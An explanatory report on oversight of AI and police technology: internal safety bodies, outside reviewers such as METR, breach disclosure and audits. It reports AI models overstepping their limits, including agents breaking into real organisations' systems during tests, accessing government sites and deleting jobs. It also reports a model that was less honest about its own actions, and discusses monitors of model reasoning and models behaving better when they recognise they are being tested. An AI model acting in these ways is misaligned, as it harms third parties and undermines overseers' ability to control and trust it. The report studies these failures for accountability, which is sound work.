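For an ordinary release at OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. If the committee disagrees, it has to intervene. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve before the company goes ahead. A chief executive can more easily get past a committee that has to intervene than an officer who has to approve, because the committee may be busy, divided or late. But OpenAI's committee is more independent of the chief executive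 than an Anthropic employee is.

How much further this division goes is debatable. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told him that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

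The Foundation also owns 26 percent of the commercial company. A delay that reduces the company's value by $10 billion would cost the Foundation $2.6 billion, which it could otherwise spend on its charitable work. Anthropic's Trust does not have this conflict because its special share gives it no right to the company's money.

### The Pentagon's testers and civilian harm staff

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The services have often spent years on a new weapon and want it to succeed. The director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress, and a major weapon cannot enter full production until the director has reported on its tests. Production can still go ahead after a damning report, but the Secretary and Congress will have been warned.

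For autonomous weapons, the testers supply much of the evidence that officials consider in the senior review.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He described some of its work as redundant and not required by law. The order did not change the director's legal powers. But if the office oversees the same number of weapons, each person must cover about twice as many, and a tester with less time is more likely to accept data from a service or contractor. Testing AI also takes more work, because a weapon's behaviour can change with each software update.

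A 2022 Pentagon plan created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and placed specialists in military commands to help prevent harm to civilians and learn from past mistakes. In early 2025 the Pentagon moved to close the centre and the policy office that worked with it. The department could not lawfully abolish the centre on its own because Congress had written it into law, but reassigning the staff was much easier than getting the law repealed.

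These specialists could not veto a strike, but they could question whether a building on a target list was still what the database described. Officials have blamed that kind of error for the Minab strike. This suggests that the Pentagon reduced a relevant safeguard in the year before the strike, though more specialists might not have prevented it, since one of them would have had to look at the right building in time.

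### A police ethics committee

West Midlands Police, the force covering Birmingham, England, set up an ethics committee in 2019 with the area's elected police and crime commissioner. Its members come from outside the force and include specialists in law and technology. They examine the force's proposed data projects and advise the chief constable, who makes the decision. The committee publishes its papers, so a chief who ignores its advice may have to explain why.

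In 2020 the committee considered a program for predicting who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. The program's developers had found a coding error, and correcting it showed that the program was far less accurate than they had claimed. The committee opposed continuing with it in that form, and the police never used it. The committee had not found the flaw itself, and there was little reason to keep a tool that did not work, but having to explain the results to outsiders made it harder to continue the project quietly.

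The committee can review only what the force submits. In January 2026 Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told Parliament that Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot had produced a reference to a football match that never took place. The force had included the match in its intelligence about fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, whom the authorities then barred from a game in Birmingham. Guildford wrote that he had until recently believed the mistake came from a Google search. If the chief constable did not know that his officers had used AI, a committee that depended on his force for information had little chance of finding out.

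### When internal checks held

OpenAI provides the clearest recent case of internal testing that stopped an AI release. On September 28, 2026, it announced that it was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch it in October. The model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more prone to going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

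OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Neither article credits the Safety and Security Committee, so the case shows that OpenAI's researchers could influence a release, but not whether the committee would use its power against the company's leaders.

Those leaders had good reasons to agree. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI also expected its next models to be more capable than the one it gave up. The delay was a setback, but releasing a model that its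 own researchers considered unreliable could have done the company more harm.

The same company's board had much less success in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, so the episode is not an example of a safety objection failing. But a board that wanted to remove a chief executive over safety would face the same employees and investors, many of whom would lose money if the company collapsed.

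The researchers in 2026 had specific test results and asked for a delay that management was willing to accept. The directors in 2023 confronted the chief executive himself, gave the public few details and depended on employees who could threaten to leave. At the Pentagon, the Secretary controlled the size of the testers' office, so he did not have to overrule them on any particular weapon.

Nixon's aides had the opposite problem, because they needed the tax officials to carry out the audits. An institution can give the people who check its AI some of the same power by making their cooperation necessary. For example, a company's systems could block a model from use until the safety officer approves it, and a police department could require an examiner's signature before a detective sees the name attached to a face match. A leader could still replace the officer or the examiner, but could no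 longer bypass them by doing nothing.

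## Finding and disclosing one's own breaches

A safety officer can block a release, or a court can punish a police department, only after somebody has found a breach. The earlier comparison of costs implies that even a huge penalty deters almost no one if the chance of detection is close to zero.

Duties to report breaches have the same weakness. California's SB 53 gives AI developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that such duties begin only once a company knows about an incident, and that finding out can be very expensive.

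Disclosing breaches gives a company some reason not to look for them. Suppose two companies each have ten breaches in a year and publish all the ones they find. One searches its records and finds eight, while the other finds two by chance. The company that searched looks four times as bad, although it can now fix eight problems and its rival only two.

### Noticing, recording and publishing

An institution notices a breach when someone there realises that it has broken its rule. It records the breach if it keeps enough evidence to reconstruct what happened, and publishes it by telling people outside. Doing one of these does not guarantee the others:

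- Anthropic kept transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its models broke into real companies' systems, but for months nobody noticed the break-ins.
- An AI agent at Anthropic deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Staff noticed because of the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it cannot confirm this because it had no log of that employee's AI use.
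- Judge Neals withdrew his flawed opinion a day after lawyers pointed out the errors, but his public notice did not mention the invented quotations.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic uses separate programs, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. They are part of the ASL-3 safeguards, which the company first switched on in May 2025. From that month until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers to help train it.

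Anthropic disclosed this on August 14, 2026, in its second Risk Report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations instead of only grading fixed answers. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic concedes that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for.

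The cause was a single setting, a flag meant for internal use that switched off both the blocking and the record of messages the filters would have flagged. If only the blocking had been off, a reviewer might have seen flagged messages from the contractor platforms and asked why the models had answered them. With both off, the platforms produced no warnings, just as if nobody had asked anything dangerous.

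Anthropic still had the conversations, so it could search them afterwards. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams, who used the same infrastructure. Another 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations on subjects with both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

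Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is, the company assumes that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks. That is plausible, but the average person on the platforms had about 2,660 exchanges, so many people could have had repeated conversations.

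The sample of red-teaming transcripts was also small. If 34 of the 378 transcripts had contained real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in twenty. Anthropic is probably right that nobody came to harm, but the review cannot replace the record the filters would have made at the time.

The discovery also led Anthropic to correct a rating in its first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the filters were still off. The company had rated the risk from already known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low without considering the contractor platforms, and in August it corrected that rating to low. In a separate decision, prompted by incidents in cybersecurity tests, it also raised its rating for misaligned behaviour by its models from very low to low.

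Anthropic learned of a smaller failure on the same platforms from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to models they were not supposed to use. For about two weeks, those models included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, again without the biological filters. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

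### Does this show that self-reporting works?

There is a good case that self-governance worked when Anthropic published an embarrassing failure. The company corrected its own rating to one that made it look worse, and explained the cause in enough detail for other companies to check for the same fault. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026), who was at first sceptical of these reports, credits the company with voluntarily revealing a lot of alarming information. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

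But the same facts show that a safeguard can fail for eleven months without anyone noticing. Anthropic has money and skilled staff, and it treats biological weapons as one of its main concerns, yet it issued a reassuring report in the tenth month of the gap. thezvi complains that such mistakes last a long time and happen on a very large scale. According to The Next Web, Anthropic now thinks it is more likely to have similar faults it does not know about.

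The episode is good evidence that Anthropic will publish a breach it has found, at least if the breach seems to have done no harm, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic finds most of its breaches.

The published Risk Report was also incomplete. Before releasing it, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft left anything out. In its review, which Anthropic published, the model criticised the company for completely redacting one of the incidents most informative about its models' alignment instead of describing it in general terms. Anthropic's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but without its review the public would know less about what the report left out.

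The drug company's quality manager tested the laboratory by secretly adding weak samples to its work. Anthropic could test its ability to detect such gaps in a similar way. It could regularly use every route by which people reach its models to send a harmless test message that the filters should block. The first such test on the contractor platforms would have revealed the gap.

### Break-ins that went unnoticed

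Anthropic found its next serious failure after a competitor disclosed a similar one. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests.

By the next day, Anthropic had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left them connected. In one incident, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran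 on 15 real systems. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic missed it for about three months but found it within about a day of starting to look, so searching was not the main difficulty.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was quicker. On August 4, it disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 and an OpenAI model had attacked real targets during tests it ran between July 25 and 28. But the institute had deliberately given the models internet access, so it had more reason to watch how they used it.

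On August 10, twenty-two members of Congress wrote to Anthropic about the break-ins (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They asked for the logs and a timeline of each incident. They also asked when staff must report such incidents to the company's leaders, and how often in the past year a model used inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised limits.

Anthropic replied on August 24. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because it included no logs and did not fully answer most of the questions, including those about internal models and reporting to leaders. He added that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's announcement, which supports this last point.

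Anthropic had a fair reason to withhold some logs, because they could expose the victims. It had promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and said that releasing more would, for now, put the affected organisations at risk. But that risk doesn't explain why it could not describe its own reporting rules or count earlier incidents.

Casar also complained that Anthropic had not said whether these three incidents were the only ones. On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company's first search had left out a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for an investigation by METR.

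Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

That result is reassuring by the same reasoning biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. They tag the fish in the first catch, then count the tagged fish in the second. If the first catch has n₁ fish and the second has n₂, of which m are tagged, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. Here, four incidents were known beforehand and the wider search found the same four, so the estimate is 4 × 4 / 4 = 4 and none would be missing. But the formula assumes that the two searches are independent, and Anthropic ran both, so it may have overlooked the same kind of incident twice.

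Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models repeatedly treated the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote about their beliefs. The July report was still worth publishing quickly, because victims needed to secure their systems and other companies needed to check their own tests.

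The Next Web calls the September search a forensic exercise that almost no other developer could carry out. A similar search would be easier for most police departments. Prosecutors would have to review 186 arrests to learn whether Miami's officers had corroborated their face matches, though they have not committed to doing so.

### Channels for staff

Staff may see a problem long before a company searches its records, but they also have to recognise that it is serious and tell someone. According to Casar, an OpenAI team had observed unauthorised communication by the company's models by late May 2026, but nobody escalated it as significant. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in nearly two months later.

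Anthropic has a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and protecting those who report them from retaliation. It issued an updated version to staff in February 2026 and made it public on March 24. The update added more channels for reports and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route is useful because an employee who sees something odd may not know whether it breaks a rule, and may not want to accuse a colleague. Anthropic's public log of changes does not include the number of reports staff have made or their outcomes.

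The log does list shortfalls that the company found when it reviewed its first year under the policy, in October 2024:

- It had finished one round of tests three days late.
- It had replaced some of the test tasks named in the policy without amending the text.
- Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.
- Tests in one area had not been designed to establish the required safety margin.

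Anthropic judged that all of these shortfalls posed minimal risk. It was right to disclose them, but admitting that a test was three days late does a company very little harm. It also dealt with some of them partly by changing the policy, for example by lengthening the interval between tests.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier model developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Staff can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The Act also requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so safety staff who report a breach of one can qualify for protection.

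Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and inform officers and directors at least once a quarter. This makes it harder for a manager to quietly drop a complaint, though the company still investigates itself.

The Act's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would probably not cover a contractor who rates answers for an outside vendor. Yet some of the 50,000 people on Anthropic's feedback platforms may have been well placed to notice that a model had answered a question it should have refused.

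There is little evidence yet of how often employees use these protections. The attorney general must publish anonymised information on employees' reports every year, starting in 2027. The New Orleans police captain who questioned the live alerts is one example of an insider whose concern had some effect.

### Who found each breach

The table shows who found the main breaches and safety failures described so far. Some of the times are approximate because the public record does not always show when a problem began or when someone first noticed it.

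| Breach or failure | Who found it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Neals's opinion with invented quotations | Lawyers for a party in the case | About three weeks |
| Judge Wingate's order with false details | The defendants | Three days at most |
| Christopher Gatlin's arrest after a face match | His lawyer | More than two years until a judge excluded the identification |
| Arrests without independent evidence at 15 police departments | Journalists | Years in some cases |
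| Live facial recognition alerts in New Orleans | A police captain and journalists | About two years |
| New Orleans officers' requests after the pause | An outside researcher | At least seven months |
| Anthropic's late or incomplete safety tests | The company | Up to a year |
| Anthropic's missing biological filters | The company | About 11 months |
| Contractors' unauthorised access to Anthropic's models | An outside tip | Several weeks |
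| Jobs deleted by an AI agent at Anthropic | The company, because of the damage | Unclear |
| Three break-ins during Anthropic's tests | The company, after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest |
| A fourth break-in during Anthropic's tests | The company, while preparing for an outside investigation | About seven months |
| Attacks by AI models during a British government test | The outside tester | Ten days at most |

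The judges' errors were discovered quickly because the parties could read the orders, but nobody outside Anthropic could see that its filters were off.

The table cannot show how institutions usually find their breaches, because it includes only the breaches that someone has found. Suppose 20 of 100 breaches leave visible errors. Outsiders find all 20, and the institutions find 8 of the other 80. A table of the 28 known cases would show that outsiders found 71 percent of them, but it would omit the 72 breaches that nobody had found.

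The times in the table are probably too short for the same reason, since the table omits any breach that has stayed hidden for five years. It also omits the Pentagon, and there is too little public information to tell whether Pentagon officials have always followed Directive 3000.09 or have broken it without outsiders finding out.

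## Review by outsiders

Preparing for an outside review can make an institution recheck its records. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used an AI agent for its first search, partly so that it could disclose the incidents quickly.

### Five tests of independence

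An outside review is an assessment by a body that the institution does not control. Control is a matter of degree, and five questions show how much of it the institution has kept:

1. Who picks the reviewer?
2. Who pays?
3. What may the reviewer see?
4. Who controls publication?
5. Must anyone act on the result?

The choice of reviewer matters even when every candidate is honest. Suppose five experts put the chance that a model will cause a disaster at 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 percent. A company that knows their views can pick the expert whose estimate is 1 percent, and she will report it honestly. The public then sees an independent estimate of 1 percent, although the experts' average is 4 percent.

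Payment makes this worse if the reviewer hopes for more work from the same client. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

An outside reviewer can check whether a company's written argument is consistent by reading it, but needs access to the company's records, systems and staff to check whether it is true.

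A company that controls which reviews are published can mislead readers without editing any of them. Suppose reviewers write ten reports on a company, six favourable and four critical, and the company blocks three of the critical ones. Readers then see seven reports, of which 86 percent are favourable instead of 60 percent, even though the reviewers can truthfully say that the company changed nothing in the published reports.

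A review can pass the first four tests and still have no effect, because the institution may be free to ignore it.

### METR's first two reviews of Anthropic

METR's first review of an Anthropic risk assessment came out in October 2025. The assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Claude models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic called the report practice for duties it might later have under its RSP, and published it with METR's review and an internal one.

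METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Anthropic had given METR an unredacted draft of the report in August, along with a draft of the internal review. METR then asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that it could compare their answers with the company's. It had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

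METR's questions exposed a mistake that someone who had read only the published report would not have known to ask about. Claude can write out its reasoning before it answers, and a monitor can read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. This works less well if training has rewarded the model for reasoning that merely looks harmless. Anthropic first indicated that its training had done this only to a negligible extent. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the extent might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

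Anthropic also addressed many of METR's other criticisms before publication. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed 3 and 9. The published review therefore understates how much METR initially criticized, but the process also improved Anthropic's report.

METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power went into the newer model, and it could not publish the company's answers to its list of assumptions. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked the review before publication but made no changes.

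METR also advised Anthropic to work harder to gather and document incidents, because a company that hardly looks for incidents learns little from not finding any. The advice was good but not binding. The earliest of the four break-ins happened within about three months, and Anthropic did not notice it until the following August.

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages missing from the public version. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. Its main concern was that a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had not caught, which suggested that there could be more. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a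 major incident.

### A survey of 16 employees

METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research. That part covers the risk that a model able to do researchers' work could greatly speed up progress in dangerous fields, including AI itself. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 because the model could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company. But the model scored too high on most of the relevant tests for them to show its limits, so the argument rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees.

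METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes several problems with the survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest estimate employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Even if all 16 had chosen it, the result would not have shown that the risk was very low, because the same answer covered a 45 percent chance and a 1 percent chance.

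Five of the 16 initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

Questioning only the people who gave alarming answers can correct mistakes in only one direction. If two of the other eleven had also misunderstood the question, the company would have had no reason to find out. Contacting all 16, or a random selection, would have been fairer.

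One of the five did not directly answer the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic still wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR objected that this counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen employees put the chance below 50 percent, some only after a follow-up, and that one did not answer.

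The survey's wording may also have influenced employees. They read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered these problems minor.

It was more concerned that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them 19 percent slower.

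METR also disputed that the conclusion followed from the survey. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose what to study, it would not have fully replaced researchers, but research could still speed up enormously.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's original report. But its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model substantially automating any dangerous field.

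Much of that reassuring evidence came after the release, so METR's agreement does little to show that Anthropic had enough evidence when it decided to release the model. METR officially began its review in March and sent Anthropic the final versions on April 27. By then the company also had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

The review led to changes. METR wrote a second version that accounted for corrections it expected Anthropic to make, including acknowledging the missing answer. METR also recommended a larger survey with more neutral wording and an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)".

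Anthropic could have vetoed the review but allowed METR to publish it without redactions. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it never appeared. Anthropic deserves credit for letting readers see that its evidence was inadequate, though that criticism was easier to accept because METR agreed with the company's conclusion.

### More access and more redactions

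METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without pay and with ten business days of access to the model. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on background information about earlier models and on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR therefore met the test for payment more clearly than the test for publication.

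On October 20, METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, this one on the risk that its models would pursue harmful aims of their own in high-stakes settings. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but they thought this was mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of the company's safeguards or training.

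The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good reason to show reviewers the private version. The weaknesses they described are also a reason to worry about future models, because limited abilities offer less protection as models become more capable.

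Anthropic still had the right to veto that review, and again did not use it. By then it had announced different terms for future work. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed.

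These terms are better than those of the pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR showed the companies a draft as a courtesy and did not need them to approve it. But any company could withdraw partway through, so one that expected a bad result could have avoided it by leaving.

Outside reviewers got more access, but readers did not see more of the evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

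METR had much less access in May than in November, but it could quote the survey's questions, so readers could judge its criticism. In November, readers had to rely more on METR's judgement. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain what to make of it, so another reviewer with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

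On the same day, METR published its review of the August report's section on automated research. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, even if they had already crossed the AI research threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The review was probably not the only reason for the announcement, since the company had already warned investors.

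### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

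METR's reviews show that it is willing to criticise Anthropic in public. But it agreed with the company's overall conclusion about risk in all five of the reviews described above. Anthropic may have been right each time, or METR may have been too ready to agree.

The absence of a catastrophe does not show that the five assessments were right. If each had missed a separate 5 percent chance of disaster, there would still have been a 77 percent chance (0.95⁵) that nothing went wrong.

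Social ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and a reviewer without them might lack the expertise to ask about training pressure on a model's reasoning. Reviewers' lack of authority is a more serious problem. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot end its examiner's access, and the examiner's agency can order changes.

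The RSP has required outside reviews of some Risk Reports since February 2026. The requirement depends partly on how capable the models are, and when Anthropic introduced it, the company said its models did not yet trigger it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. The policy gives METR, customers and the government no such right.

Anthropic and other companies pledged under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Using several reviewers reduces the danger of one being too close to the company, but only if they reach their conclusions separately and Anthropic does not drop the most critical one.

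### Reviewers that the institution did not choose

New York City requires outside review of its police. In 2013 it created an inspector general for the police department and placed the office in the city's Department of Investigation. Under the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020, the inspector general audits the police each year to check whether they follow their published surveillance policies.

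An institution can weaken outside review by writing vague rules, even if it did not choose the reviewer. In November 2022, the inspector general reported that the police had largely met the basic requirements of the Act. But many of their policies used similar general language for different technologies and lacked the detail needed for a full audit. An inspector can check whether a supervisor approved every search, for example, but not whether officers used a system "appropriately".

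The inspector general made 15 recommendations, and the department refused most of them. The department has to respond in writing to the inspector general's reports, but it does not have to agree with them.

The city council then amended the law in 2025 to require the police to give the inspector general an itemised list of their surveillance technologies and to audit their own use of facial recognition. The inspector general could not force the police to accept a recommendation, but its report gave the council specific problems to fix.

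In *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Fourteen had used facial recognition systems belonging to states, cities or companies to support criminal investigations, and 13 of those agencies did not keep track of which outside systems their employees used.

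One agency initially told the GAO that its employees did not use such systems, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches. The agency may have been honest in its first answer, so auditors should also ask how an institution knows what it tells them.

The GAO recommended that all 13 agencies track their employees' use of outside systems and assess the risks. Twelve agreed fully and the Postal Service agreed in part.

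The GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) examined seven agencies in the Justice and Homeland Security departments. All seven at first let staff use facial recognition services without requiring training in the technology, and staff ran about 60,000 searches while no training was required. At the FBI, only 10 of the 196 people who had used one service had completed such training.

The GAO cannot order an agency to follow its recommendations, but agencies must tell Congress what they have done about them. The GAO also lists unfulfilled recommendations on its website until the agency acts or the GAO closes them, which makes it harder for everyone to forget that the agency promised to act.

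| Test | METR, under the October 2026 terms | New York's police inspector general | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the reviewer? | Anthropic | The city's Department of Investigation | The President appoints its head, with the Senate's consent |
| Who pays? | METR relies on donations | The city | Congress |
| What may it see? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Police records, including a full list of technologies since the 2025 amendments | Agency records, with some legal limits |
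| Who controls publication? | METR, except for redactions in preset categories | The inspector general | The GAO, except for classified or sensitive material |
| Must anyone act? | No | The police must reply but can refuse | Agencies must report to Congress but can refuse |

METR probably has the best access of the three because its researchers work alongside the staff they assess. The public reviewers are more secure, since neither the police nor a federal agency can dismiss them for an unwelcome report.

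### Scores based on public documents

Researchers can also review a company without its cooperation by reading what it publishes. The company cannot choose the reviewers, offer them private material in exchange for a milder report, or block the result, but the reviewers see only what it discloses.

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as safety testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company's publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent.

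The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent.

The zeros show that outsiders had no public evidence of security at eleven companies, not that those companies left their models unprotected. A company with excellent security that kept the details secret to avoid helping thieves would receive the same zero as a company with no security. The lack of public evidence is a problem in itself when a company has publicly promised to protect something.

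The French nonprofit SaferAI scored companies' written safety policies instead. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it applied 65 criteria, based on risk management in other safety-critical industries, to twelve frameworks. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52 percent. Companies generally did not set numerical limits on acceptable risk or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

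A simplified item on pausing shows how this kind of scoring works:

| What the framework contains | Points |
|---|---|
| Nothing about pausing | 0 |
| A statement that the company will consider a pause | 1 |
| A commitment to pause under stated conditions | 2 |

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, which includes a promise to pause, gets 2 points, and version 3.4 gets 1. Yet Anthropic was operating under version 3.4 when it announced its November 2026 pause in releases.

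The score is still informative, because the old text contained a definite promise that outsiders could hold Anthropic to. But the score measures only the written policy, so a company can score well during a serious failure. Someone scoring the policy while Anthropic's biological filters were off on the contractor platforms would have had no reason to lower the score.

Public documents are a much better test when the promise is to publish. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed, but only twelve had published a framework by the end of 2025. The other eight may have had careful internal policies, but they had broken their promise to publish.

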